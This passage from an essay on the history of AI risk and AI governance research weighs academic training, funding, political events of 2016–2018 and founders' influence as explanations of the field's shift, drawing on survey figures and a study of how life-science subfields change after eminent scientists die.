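The choice of subject depends more on training than on politics, and the surveys are also more informative about training. In 2014, 625 of the LessWrong respondents worked in or studied computing, and 71 were in finance or economics. Only 34, or 2.3%, were in a social science other than economics and psychology. A field that recruited 30 of these respondents at random would have had about 22 members who were not libertarians but, on average, fewer than one political scientist, sociologist or anthropologist. That shortage was much more extreme than any political imbalance, so an explanation of why the field was slow to study states and companies should begin there.

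Social scientists were still scarce in 2023, when they made up 2% of LessWrong respondents. Among effective altruists in 2018, the most common subjects of study were computer science, mathematics and philosophy. Garfinkel thought the number of mathematicians and computer scientists might itself justify some of the movement's emphasis on AI, because people should do work that suits their skills.

Political scientists also had their own reasons for staying away from AI governance. Dafoe said that almost everyone he spoke to considered the subject important, but that it did not suit the methods some of them preferred, because nobody can run experiments on the future or collect statistics about it. A young scholar who needed publications would have been taking a risk by working on it. Both obstacles lay inside university departments, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky had no influence. Economists moved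 faster, and Dafoe named Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones among those already studying how AI might affect growth and employment.

People's academic training also affected what they did once they joined the field. Many members of Dafoe's group read about the American proposals of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, as one would expect of scholars of war and peace. But Shulman had compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2009, before any political scientist joined. The new disciplines made such comparisons deeper and more common, but the first one didn't depend on them. Nor do they explain why the rise came in 2016–2018, because political science existed throughout the years when the field ignored it.

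Money explains the size of the change better than its direction. A lack of money may have delayed Bostrom's policy centre, but it does not explain the case of OpenAI, whose founders had plenty from the start. Nor does it explain the case of MIRI, which continued its mathematical research after receiving a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016.

### Political events

Several political shocks also occurred between 2016 and 2018, but most came too late to have prompted the field's rise.

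Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, and Americans elected Donald Trump that November. Both votes started arguments about online persuasion, which may have made governments and donors more interested in AI policy. But by then Bostrom had his policy centre and OpenAI was running. The Leverhulme Centre had opened or was about to, and Crawford and Whittaker were organising their symposium with the Obama White House or had just held it. Dafoe, Garfinkel and Anderljung mention neither vote when they describe how they joined.

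China published its national AI plan in July 2017, the same month that Dafoe finished the first draft of his agenda. The plan therefore cannot have inspired the draft, but it clearly influenced later work, including Ding's report and the paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The plan and the new researchers' training are both good explanations of why they paid so much attention to competition between states, and the two probably reinforced each other.

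Putin's remark about leading in AI came in September 2017, after nearly all the groups had started. According to Dafoe, Putin also said that a race would be dangerous and that Russia would share its AI with the world, which Dafoe compared to OpenAI's early position. The newspapers mostly left that out. The remark may have affected how researchers wrote about races, but it cannot explain why they began studying races.

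In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. This scandal, more than any other event, should have drawn attention to private power. AI Now had already been criticising companies for more than a year, so the scandal could at most have given it a larger audience. In the full agenda that Dafoe published five months later, the tyrant was still a political leader. The agenda may have been too far advanced for major changes, but an explanation based on political shocks would predict a stronger reaction.

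No single cause explains every case. The growing belief that powerful AI might come soon best explains when Dafoe and Karnofsky acted, and money best explains when Bostrom did. OpenAI's founders were responding to a particular company, and AI Now's founders were responding to software that public agencies and employers were already using. Differences in training explain much of what each group then wrote. Political differences are clearest in the remedies the groups preferred and in AI Now's distance from the others.

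### When a founder disappears

These cases don't show how much influence founders normally have. A field might have changed sooner without its founders, but this is hard to test with AI risk research alone because it has only one history. It is easier to test in biology, where there are many fields to compare.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died while still active in research. The title refers to Max Planck's remark that new ideas succeed because their opponents eventually die. For each scientist, the economists identified small subfields in which he or she had been prominent, using an algorithm that groups papers on closely related topics. They matched these with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived, and compared how many papers appeared in each before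 and after the death. Since an early death has little to do with the state of a subfield, a difference that appears afterwards is good evidence of the scientist's effect on it.

After a star died, former collaborators published about a fifth less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. In a subfield with 10 papers a year from collaborators and 90 from everyone else, that would mean a change to about 8 and 97. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited and drew on different earlier research. Many came from people who had worked in other fields.

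Few of the stars had been able to block newcomers directly, for instance by editing a journal or sitting on a grant committee. Outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. They were also slower to enter after a star's death if the star's close colleagues still controlled journals or funding, or if the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group.

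This supports the second part of the political explanation, which holds that founders go on shaping a field through the people around them. Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety community as a close network of this kind. The evidence also suggests that founders can discourage outsiders without intending to, as Crawford's remark about affluent white men implied. But the average effect is modest, and far too small to determine what a field studies. An 8% rise after a death means that living stars were holding back about 7 in every 100 papers that outsiders would otherwise have written.

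The AI cases also look different from the biological ones, in which outsiders became more prominent after a field lost a star and the star's collaborators became less so. Outsiders entered AI governance while both founders were alive and active, and one founder helped recruit them. The closest the field has come to losing a star is Oxford's closure of Bostrom's institute, and most of the people who revived research on power concentration soon afterwards were already in the field.

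The comparison is limited because Bostrom did not die or stop writing, and one closure cannot show what usually happens. The biologists worked in large, established sciences with many laboratories and public money, while the study of AI risk before 2016 had a few dozen people and a handful of donors, so each founder could have had much more influence than a typical star. The outsiders in Azoulay and colleagues' study brought different knowledge to a subject, but the study measured papers and citations and gives no indication that their politics differed from those of the scientists they followed.
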